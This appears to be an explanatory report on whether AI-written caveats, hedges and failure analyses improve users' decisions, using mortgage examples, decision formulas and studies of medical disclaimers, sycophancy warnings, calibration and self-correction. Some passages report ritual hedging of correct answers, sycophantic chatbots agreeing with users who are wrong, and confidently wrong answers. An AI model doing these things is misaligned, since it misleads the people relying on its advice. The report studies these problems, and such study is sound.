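# Do Model-Written Failure Analyses Improve User Decisions, or Only Add Hedging?

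## What a model-written failure analysis is and how it could help

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice about loans, symptoms, contracts and computer code. The answers come from a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, and some of them are wrong. Many answers therefore come with some warning of their weaknesses, such as a line at the bottom of the screen, a "probably" or a paragraph of objections. In this report, "failure analysis" means any text of this kind, in which a model describes how its own answer or plan could be wrong.

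A model-written failure analysis is useful only if it leads people to make better decisions. Ideally, readers reject bad advice and still follow good advice. But they might instead become wary of all advice, or skip the caveats and do what they had already planned. Few experiments test full model-written analyses, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as warnings, expressions of doubt and planning exercises for human teams.

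### One piece of advice, qualified five ways

Suppose a buyer needs a $300,000 mortgage. The bank offers 5.5% fixed for five years, or a variable rate that starts at 5%. The buyer asks a chatbot which to take. It recommends the fixed rate because the buyer's budget is tight and a rise in rates would hurt more than the extra $1,500 or so of interest in the first year. The chatbot could add any of the following to its answer.

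- A generic disclaimer: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." This is a fixed warning that does not vary with the answer. The same words would appear under advice to take the variable rate, or under a soup recipe.
- A hedge: "The fixed rate is probably the better choice." The wording signals doubt and gives no hint of what might be wrong.
- A specific caveat: "This assumes you keep the loan for five years. If you sell sooner, the bank may charge 3% of the balance, about $9,000." It names a particular claim, step or assumption that may be wrong.
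- A counterargument section: several sentences making the case for the variable rate, which starts cheaper, may fall, and may be easier to leave. The passage argues against the model's own answer.
- A pre-mortem: "It is 2030 and you regret fixing. You took a job in another city, sold the house and paid the exit charge." The exercise, which people used on their own projects before chatbots existed, assumes that the plan has already failed and asks for the reasons.

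The buyer can check whether the specific caveat applies, because the exit charge is in the bank's paperwork and the buyer knows far better than the model whether a move is likely. The word "probably" gives the buyer nothing to look up. But specific text can mislead in a way that a generic disclaimer hardly can. If this bank has no exit charge, the caveat may frighten the buyer away from good advice. The longer forms carry more of this risk, because a model told to write a counterargument will produce one even when the advice is sound.

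### Where the text comes from

The simplest way to get a failure analysis is for the user to ask the model for three ways the plan might go wrong. A company can also instruct the model to end every recommendation with a list of risks. Or it can put a fixed warning under the chat box, which doesn't require a model and may be there partly to limit the company's liability.

Training also affects how much a model hedges. People or other models grade sample answers, and training shifts the model towards whatever earns high grades. The model will hedge more if graders punish confident mistakes heavily, and less if they like brisk answers. Neither preference does much to make the model hedge on the answers that are wrong rather than on others.

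Users' tastes also affect how many caveats a model gives. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the GPT-5.3 Instant model in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and the change reflected user feedback about tone, relevance and flow. Users may well be right that a caveat is tiresome, but a tiresome caveat might still prevent a mistake, and the entry has no figures on mistakes.

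Developers also publish rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, a model should mention its doubts if they would change what the user does, or ought to change it, and the duty is stronger when the doubt is greater or a mistake would cost more. OpenAI then ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

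1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Hedging therefore helps when the answer is wrong but does harm when it is right. The ranking doesn't show the size of either effect, but suppose, for illustration, that hedging a wrong answer does four times as much good as hedging a right answer does harm. Hedging then helps on balance when the chance of error is above one in five, since at one in five the benefit from each wrong answer equals the harm from four right ones. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong cannot apply this threshold case by case, so it can only hedge every answer or none.

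The worked examples in the document favour specific wording. A wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem is a minor issue if the model names the assumption it is unsure of, but a violation if the model states the solution confidently. A correct answer that opens with "If I remember correctly" is also a minor issue, because the doubt is needless. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model breaks the rules by replying only that everything is speculation. An acceptable reply separates what reports suggest from what is a guess, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. Elsewhere OpenAI warns against "excessive qualifications", though only for questions with no real moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. A separate rule on honesty, that the model should give a readable account of the possible side effects of its advice, comes closer to asking for a failure analysis.

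OpenAI has revised the document twice since then, and the release notes for August 2026 list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model, Claude, and plays a direct part in training.

These rules don't guarantee what a user sees. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's released models do not yet fully match the rules. Expressing the right amount of doubt may need its own training technique. The guideline on uncertainty is also only a default, so a bank that builds a mortgage assistant on an OpenAI model could ask for more caveats or fewer. Anthropic likewise concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its constitution.

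### The decline of the medical disclaimer

AI models' answers to medical questions have become less likely to include a disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek 500 medical questions, three times each. They drew the questions from common online searches by patients, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

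The fall is large, but the data include only one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and four from 2025. These are release years, and the researchers queried all the models between February and April 2025. Models from the same year also differed widely. Among those from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attached a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. By that definition, disclaimers had nearly disappeared from the newest models. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used a broader scale that included referrals to a doctor. They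 sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional.

A newer count, from November 2026, shows a similar pattern. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models a set of 19 mental-health cases and collected 35,055 answers. Of these, 11% contained a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor, and 85% recommended seeing a professional. A language model classified the answers and may have overcounted referrals. In a sample that people also checked, the human coders found a referral in 74% of answers and the model found one in 85%.

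The questions differ between the studies, so the rise from 0.97% to 11% doesn't show a recovery. The difference matters a lot for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which disclaimed in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, a model of the same name did so in 24% of answers to people describing a relative, 12% of answers to people describing themselves and 4% of answers to clinicians. Flathers and colleagues also found no clear pattern across generations of models. Of the 41 models, 21 used the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus used it in 91%. A later model in that family, Qwen 3.8 Max, almost never used it.

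Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher interviewed for O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, suggests that companies may have dropped the disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users, though he is guessing from outside those companies. A kinder possible explanation is that better models need the warning less. On medical images, Sharma and colleagues found fewer disclaimers from the models that diagnosed more accurately (a correlation of −0.64). They still see a danger in this, because even an accurate model makes mistakes.

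Counts of generic disclaimers also miss specific caveats, which are more useful. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, grades "disclaimer density" on five steps, from no disclaimers to answers that disclaimers dominate. An answer at the bottom of that scale could still contain an excellent specific caveat. Specific caveats can be routine even where generic disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" are rare. In the mental-health study, 539 of the 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug is not a first choice.

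### Trust, reliance and the four links

These figures describe only what models write. Describing how readers respond requires distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, such as a buyer's belief that the chatbot is good at mortgages. Reliance is behaviour, such as signing for the fixed rate because the chatbot recommended it. A buyer who distrusts chatbots may still follow the advice because the bank is about to close, and one who trusts the chatbot may still do what their father did. A caveat that lowers trust therefore doesn't necessarily prevent bad loans. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right.

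For a failure analysis to prevent one, four links have to hold.

To help, a failure analysis has to point at a real error. If a fixed-rate mortgage is a mistake because the buyer will move in two years, a paragraph on inflation forecasts does not help. Models' warnings may not do this. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a small study with ten invented eye cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful. The wording of warnings may instead depend on how serious the situation looks. Reis and colleagues found that all four models they tested gave stronger referrals for more urgent queries, which is sensible, but they did not check whether the medical advice was correct. A model can be right about an emergency and wrong about a minor problem,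 so a stronger referral does not necessarily mean the answer is more likely to be wrong.

A caveat can help only if the user notices it. One in the ninth paragraph, or under a heading the user has learned to scroll past, will probably not help.

To benefit from a failure analysis, the user has to believe it selectively. Models attach caveats to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a loan buyer who believes every caveat will turn down good loans too. The user needs some knowledge of the case to judge which caveats apply.

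The user also has to be able to act on the analysis. The buyer can ring the bank about the exit charge, but would find it much harder to act on "interest rates are difficult to predict". Models sometimes give more usable warnings to the people who need them least. Flathers and colleagues quote an answer that told a clinician to limit a sedative to two to four weeks at a stated dose, while patients and caregivers were told that "tolerance and dependence develop quickly".

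Because all four links must hold, the losses at each one compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds 70% of the time. Out of 100 pieces of bad advice, the caveat would identify the real fault in 70 cases. The reader would notice it in 49 of those, believe it in 34 and be able to act on it in 24. The failure analysis would not prevent the mistake in the other 76 cases.

### Two views of the same paragraph

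A model-written failure analysis could help because the model and the user have different information. The model was trained on many accounts of how mortgages go wrong, while the buyer knows about a job offer in another city. A sentence about exit charges lets the buyer see that taking the job could trigger them, a connection neither the model nor the buyer could have made alone.

Sceptics reply that the text is mostly ritual hedging, meaning caveats that neither vary with the risk of error nor help the user decide. Grading and product design can produce such caveats without anyone intending it. It is also unclear why a model that can find a flaw in its own answer would not correct it. A partial answer is that a model can correct an arithmetic slip before it answers, but it cannot look up whether the buyer will move house, so a caveat may be the best it can do. This suggests that failure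 analyses can help most when the advice depends on facts that only the user has, and less when the model has made an error it does not detect.

If failure analyses help, buyers who read them turn down more of the bad loans and keep taking the good ones. If the analyses only add hedging, buyers turn down more of both or decide as they did before.

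## How to tell a better decision from a more cautious one

Suppose the bank in the mortgage example adds caveats to its own chatbot, and buyers start rejecting more of the chatbot's advice. The increase in rejections alone doesn't show that buyers are deciding better. The bank also has to know which advice was right and count the responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Three numbers describe the result. Let q be the share of the advice that is right, a the share of right advice that people accept, and b the share of wrong advice that they accept. A response is appropriate if the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so the share of appropriate responses is

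q·a + (1 − q)(1 − b)

The difference a − b is called discrimination. It equals 1 for someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong, and 0 for someone who accepts both at the same rate.

### An example with 1,000 recommendations

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and users accept 90% of its advice whether it is right or wrong, then out of 1,000 recommendations they accept 720 of the 800 right ones and reject 20 of the 200 wrong ones. They respond appropriately to 740 recommendations, or 74%.

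Now suppose a generic disclaimer makes the users warier of everything, and both acceptance rates fall to 75%. The users reject 30 more wrong recommendations, but also 120 more right ones. The share of appropriate responses drops to 65%.

A targeted caveat, which appears mainly on wrong answers, might instead lower acceptance of right advice to 87% and of wrong advice to 50%. Users would then reject 80 more wrong recommendations and only 24 more right ones, and the share would rise to about 80%.

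| | Right advice accepted (of 800) | Wrong advice rejected (of 200) | Appropriate responses | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 720 | 20 | 74% | 0 |
| Generic disclaimer | 600 | 50 | 65% | 0 |
| Targeted caveat | 696 | 100 | 79.6% | 0.37 |
| Accept everything | 800 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 200 | 20% | 0 |

In the fourth row, users who accept everything without reading it score slightly higher than users with a good targeted caveat. When most advice is right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reader has to be very good at spotting errors to beat blind acceptance. Users who check nothing can therefore have a high share of appropriate responses, and only their discrimination of 0 shows that they aren't checking.

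### The break-even condition

Suppose a caveat lowers a by Δa and b by Δb. The new share of appropriate responses is q(a − Δa) + (1 − q)(1 − b + Δb). Subtracting the old share leaves (1 − q)Δb − qΔa, so the caveat helps only if

(1 − q)Δb > qΔa

The left side is the gain from rejecting more wrong advice, and the right side is the loss from rejecting more right advice. If the caveat reduces acceptance of right advice, it improves decisions only if acceptance of wrong advice falls more than q/(1 − q) times as much. At 80% accuracy, that threshold is 4. In the example, acceptance of wrong advice falls as much as acceptance of right advice with the generic disclaimer, and about 13 times as much with the targeted caveat.

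The required ratio rises steeply as models improve. It has to exceed 19 when the advice is right 95% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. If the targeted caveat produced the same acceptance rates at 95% accuracy, it would lower the share of appropriate responses slightly, from 86% to about 85%. So a company that tests a caveat on one model can't assume it will still help on the next.

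A caveat that lowers both rates equally helps only when more than half of the advice is wrong. An experiment's result therefore depends on how much of the advice the researchers choose to make wrong. If they make half of it wrong, the generic disclaimer in the example appears harmless, with 50% of responses appropriate before and after. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the same change in behaviour lowers the share of appropriate responses by nine percentage points.

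### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far both mistakes have counted equally, which is seldom realistic. Let W be the loss from accepting wrong advice and R the loss from rejecting right advice. The condition becomes

(1 − q)·W·Δb > q·R·Δa

Suppose that taking a bad fixed-rate mortgage costs a buyer $9,000 and turning down a good one costs $1,500. Per 1,000 buyers, the generic disclaimer prevents 30 bad loans, which saves $270,000, but also leads buyers to turn down 120 good ones, which costs $180,000. The net saving is $90 per buyer, compared with $684 for the targeted caveat.

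So a generic disclaimer can be worth adding when mistakes are expensive enough, which in this example means that following bad advice costs more than four times as much as missing good advice. But buyers who ignored the chatbot completely would each save $540 compared with buyers who saw no caveat, six times what the disclaimer saves. If users cannot tell right advice from wrong, any cost ratio that justifies making them a little more cautious also justifies making them reject all of it. In that case, the bank should probably withdraw the chatbot rather than add a disclaimer.

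The targeted caveat does not have this problem. It beats both accepting all advice and rejecting all of it, as long as following a piece of bad advice does between about 1.04 and 7 times as much harm as missing a piece of good advice. These calculations leave out the time people spend reading caveats, which would make every form look worse, especially the long ones.

### Higher thresholds and sharper judgement

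Signal-detection theory, developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, describes the difference more generally. The user forms an impression of how sound each piece of advice is and accepts the advice if that impression passes a threshold. Right advice looks sounder on average, but some wrong advice also looks excellent.

A generic disclaimer raises the user's threshold for accepting advice. They accept less advice, whether right or wrong, and are no better at telling the two apart. A specific caveat on a wrong answer makes that answer look worse without changing how other answers look. This increases the user's sensitivity, which is the difference between how right and wrong advice look to them.

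Researchers can calculate both quantities from the two acceptance rates if they assume that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(a) − z(b), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The threshold, written c, is −½[z(a) + z(b)], and a higher value means more caution. In the example, the generic disclaimer moves c from −1.28 to −0.67 and leaves d′ at 0. The targeted caveat raises d′ to 1.13 and moves c to −0.56, so by this measure its readers are slightly more cautious overall than the disclaimer's readers. Caution can increase while judgement improves, which is one reason why researchers can learn little from a fall in overall acceptance.

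Discrimination can change even when only the threshold has moved. For example, users with a d′ of 1 might accept 95% of right advice and 74% of wrong advice. A disclaimer that only raises their threshold could lower these rates to 69% and 31%. Their discrimination would then rise from 0.21 to 0.38, even though, with advice that is right 80% of the time, the share of appropriate responses would fall from 81% to 69%. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a study publishes a, b and q rather than only one summary figure.

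Real interfaces can have either effect. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as a lower threshold would. Sources that users could check reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones, which looks more like a gain in sensitivity.

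### What counts as accepting advice

The formulas assume that someone can mark each piece of advice as right or wrong and each response as an acceptance or a rejection. This is easy for a multiple-choice question and much harder for a conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that overreliance commonly includes not only accepting wrong advice but also handing a task to a system when that is undesirable.

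A language model's output can be partly correct, or can concern a question with no agreed answer, such as a career choice or an ethical dilemma. For partly correct answers, researchers could score each claim separately and record which ones the user kept. Questions with no agreed answer may have to stay outside the formula. Advice about the future needs particular care, because a fixed rate can be the right choice for a nervous buyer and still turn out badly when rates fall. It is fairer to judge such advice by what the buyer and the model could have known at the time.

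Rejecting wrong advice does not always lead to the right decision either. It does in the mortgage example because there are only two options. But someone who rejects a chatbot's wrong diagnosis may settle on a different wrong diagnosis, and the formula would still count the rejection as appropriate. When there are more than two options, researchers should also check whether the final decision is correct.

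Records of past incidents can't supply the missing rates. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Overreliance made up a sustained share of the incidents from 2015 to 2025. But the database doesn't record how often people received wrong advice and rejected it, so nobody can calculate b from it. It also probably includes few cases where people missed out by ignoring good advice.

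### Why trust ratings cannot replace behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is far easier than finding out whether they followed its bad advice, but trust ratings may not show how much people rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues list reasons other than trust for relying on a system, such as saving time or seeing what it can do.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, an interface that provides something unusually close to a failure analysis. It breaks a model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one in the papers. It then marks unsupported claims and points in the papers that the answer left out. These marks work much like specific caveats, although a separate checking process produces them.

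The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 people from a research organisation. Each participant did one task with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that only cited sources. In each task they questioned a model about papers and then edited a text the model had written. Participants trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail. Their reliance on the model and their confidence in their edited texts did not change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking claims, the lack of time and the extra information cluttering the screen.

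With 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance. The researchers measured reliance by edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the model's text and the participant's final version, adjusted for length. By this measure, someone who rewrites three correct sentences and leaves a false one in place appears less reliant than someone who corrects one wrong number. Estimating a and b requires knowing whether people changed the right things, which edit distance doesn't measure.

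*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers instructed a chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, then asked 2,610 people to talk to it about a real personal conflict. One group saw no label. Others saw a banner above the chat. One version said that the chatbot was AI, another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added a sentence to that warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

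The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's moral trustworthiness by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and of its objectivity by 0.11. People also said they were less likely to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change how right people thought they were, or whether they planned to apologise or make amends. The researchers cite similar results from political discussions, where warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused.

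The contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they changed perceived objectivity, but only the change in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The team had also decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four comparisons for the explicit warnings, only the longer warning's effect on plans to make amends met that standard. The experiment therefore shows that warnings can lower ratings without a clear change in influence, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

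The study also cannot show whether anyone decided better. The chatbot took the user's side in every conversation, and some of those users were presumably right, but a warning that made all of them doubt themselves would still have counted as a success.

A warning can also reduce a model's influence with little change in how much people say they trust AI. In two experiments, Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that models can make honest mistakes, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%, but general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Measuring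 only trust would have missed the warning's effect on attitudes.

In another experiment, ratings and influence changed together. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. An "AI-generated" label didn't change the chatbot's influence or how warmly people rated it. When people also read the chatbot's instructions, including its aim to persuade them, the average shift in attitudes fell from about 13 points to 6.3, and they rated the chatbot about 5 points colder. Together with the sycophancy study, these results include nearly every combination of changes in ratings and influence, so a change in one is a poor guide to the other.

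Ratings may depend on features of a conversation other than the chatbot's reliability. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people enjoyed a chatbot because it validated them. A reliable chatbot may do less of that. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of one model. When a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a false answer, a version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the standard version. In separate conversations about opinions, people rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 out of 5 on average, and in the standard version at 4.26. These conversations had no right answers, so the result doesn't show that people prefer false ones, and tone may explain part of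 the difference. But a company that chose between the two versions on these ratings alone would have picked the less reliable one.

Expert predictions about how AI advice affects people's choices are not a safe substitute for measuring those choices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, and most surveyed experts expected it to push people further towards what they already favoured. But on average it moved them away from their initial leanings, apparently because the information in the advice outweighed the flattery.

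Even measuring behaviour can't show whether people decided better or only more cautiously if the study measures only how much they were influenced. In both persuasion experiments, a smaller change of mind could mean that people had rejected misleading arguments, or that they had discounted sound ones too. Most of the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so their answers couldn't be scored as right or wrong. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general, and should test how the warning affects persuasion that benefits people. A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories would be a useful test case, because a warning that halved its influence could do harm.

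## Checking whether a model's caveats point at its real errors

The targeted caveat in the mortgage example improves decisions because it appears mainly on wrong answers. A real chatbot's caveats may not, but the bank can check this before any customer sees them by comparing the caveats in a sample of answers with the errors in those answers.

### Auditing a sample of answers

Suppose the bank collects 500 of the chatbot's recommendations, and its mortgage advisers find that 100 are wrong. The chatbot attached a specific caveat to 200 of the 500.

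| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a caveat | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Without a caveat | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Precision is the share of caveated answers that are wrong, 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that have a caveat, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that have a caveat, 140 out of 400, or 35%.

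Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate of error, which is the share of all answers that are wrong. Here it is 20%, so caveats placed at random would also have a precision of about 20%. The chatbot's precision is only slightly higher. Recall can mislead too, because a chatbot that put a caveat on every answer would have a recall of 100%.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose readers respond to every caveat in the same way, so that each one makes them reject the advice a little more often. Acceptance of wrong advice then falls in proportion to recall, and acceptance of right advice falls in proportion to the false-alarm rate. The break-even condition becomes

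precision > R / (R + W)

where R is again the loss from rejecting right advice and W the loss from accepting wrong advice. If the two mistakes are equally bad, more than half of the answers with a caveat have to be wrong, and a precision of 30% makes decisions worse. With the mortgage costs of $1,500 and $9,000, the threshold is only about 14%. But random caveats would pass that threshold too, so the bank should want a precision above both the threshold and the base rate. Readers who can tell which caveats apply to them could benefit from a lower precision.

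These figures only measure where the caveats appear. A caveat about inflation counts as a hit if the answer is wrong for any reason, so the advisers should also check whether each caveat names the actual error. If 36 of the 60 hits do, the stricter precision is 18% and the stricter recall is 36%.

Some caveats are hard to score because they depend on facts the buyer has not mentioned. For example, "This assumes you keep the loan for five years" can accompany an answer that is right given what the buyer typed. One solution is to write complete customer files, show the chatbot part of each file, and mark its advice against the whole file. If the full file shows that the buyer will move in two years, advice to take the fixed rate is wrong, and the caveat gives the reason. The advisers should also mark the errors before they read the caveats, because a plausible caveat may lead them to mark a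 sound answer as wrong.

### The shuffle check

The stricter precision of 18% has no obvious baseline. The bank can't compare it with the 20% base rate, because a random caveat on a wrong answer will usually describe the wrong fault. A shuffle check could supply the baseline, though the test is only a proposal so far.

The bank randomly reassigns the caveats among the 200 answers that have one. Advisers who don't know which pairs are original then count the caveats that name a real error in the answer they are paired with. Repeating the shuffle shows how much the count varies by chance. If the original pairs produce 36 matches and the shuffled pairs produce about 35, the caveats carry no information about the particular answer. If the shuffled pairs produce about five, most of the original matches depend on which answer the caveat was written for.

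The swaps should stay among similar questions, because otherwise the chatbot could pass the check just by staying on topic. A caveat about exit charges, for example, won't fit a question about home insurance. Caveats that fail the check may still be true and worth knowing, but the bank could print them once in a leaflet instead of having a model write them under every answer.

### Calibration and AUROC

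Much of the research on whether models flag their real errors uses numbers rather than written caveats, because a model's statement that it is 80% sure is easy to score. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level.

| Question | Result | Chatbot A's confidence | Chatbot B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 95% | 60% |
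| 2 | Right | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | Right | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | Wrong | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Wrong | 60% | 60% |

The bank would learn much more from chatbot A's confidence than from chatbot B's, even though A is overconfident and B is perfectly calibrated. B is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% of them right, so no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A's average confidence is too high, at 79%, but a caveat on every answer below 85% would cover both of its errors and only one of its right answers.

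The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Chatbot A ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. All six are ties for chatbot B, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

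The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, mixes the two qualities and barely differs between the chatbots (0.22 for A and 0.24 for B, where lower is better). *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both report AUROC alongside calibration because confidence can match accuracy on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC matters more for placing caveats, since the bank can correct a chatbot that is always 19 points too confident but can't rank answers that all have the same confidence.

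### Hedging words, confidence and error

A hedge can warn of an error only if its wording reflects the model's confidence and that confidence predicts whether the answer is right. Recent studies find weaknesses in both relationships.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied whether the wording of a model's hedges reflects its confidence. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict it. They then averaged the confidence of all sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". This test is lenient because a model could use "perhaps" when it is very confident and still do well, provided that it always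 used the word that way.

The phrases had fairly steady meanings within one dataset but not across datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase differed from its confidence in new sentences by 0.11 when the questions came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gaps were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence, and their ranking changed a lot between datasets.

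Most models ranked their phrases more consistently than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model, Qwen3-32B. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

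Part of the trouble may be that models are poor at turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts and asked them to pick descriptions from fixed lists, such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain". The models usually picked the same description for the same forecast, but the order of their descriptions often contradicted the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the key statistics directly did not fix this. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

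Liu and Cohan measured confidence by agreement between answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as confident. Whether confidence predicts error is a separate question, and the evidence on recent flagship models is discouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 41 questions about invented financial documents and required a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. When irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%, and Sánchez concludes that a model "states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong".

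In a separate quiz on reading charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average confidence of 97.8 and got 84.3% right, while Fable 5 gave 89.3 and got 97.1% right. A user choosing between them by confidence would have picked the less accurate model. The document test is small, and Sánchez audited its automatic grader and found that several of the conclusions depended on how it marked answers.

A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will commit to an answer than to whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models stated their confidence and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In 14 of 16 comparisons, confidence was more closely related to that choice than to correctness. The median effect size (partial eta squared,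 a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for) was 0.25 for the choice and 0.06 for correctness.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that stated confidence predicted whether two smaller models would detect their own errors far better than the probabilities the models had assigned to the words of the answer. Activity inside the models just after the answer predicted detection better still, and also predicted which errors they could correct. So the models contained information about their errors that did not appear in their text. Training may help models express more of it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised overconfident errors made a confidently wrong model "uncertain when wrong", without making its reasoning less accurate.

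### How well models find their own mistakes

Low confidence can justify a hedge, but a specific caveat requires the model to find the actual mistake. One obstacle is that models may overlook an error in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, and let the model continue. Tsui defines the blind spot as

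1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when it is the user's)

On very easy questions, such as which letter follows A, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user's message contained an error and 42.7% of the time when its own text did, a blind spot of 57%.

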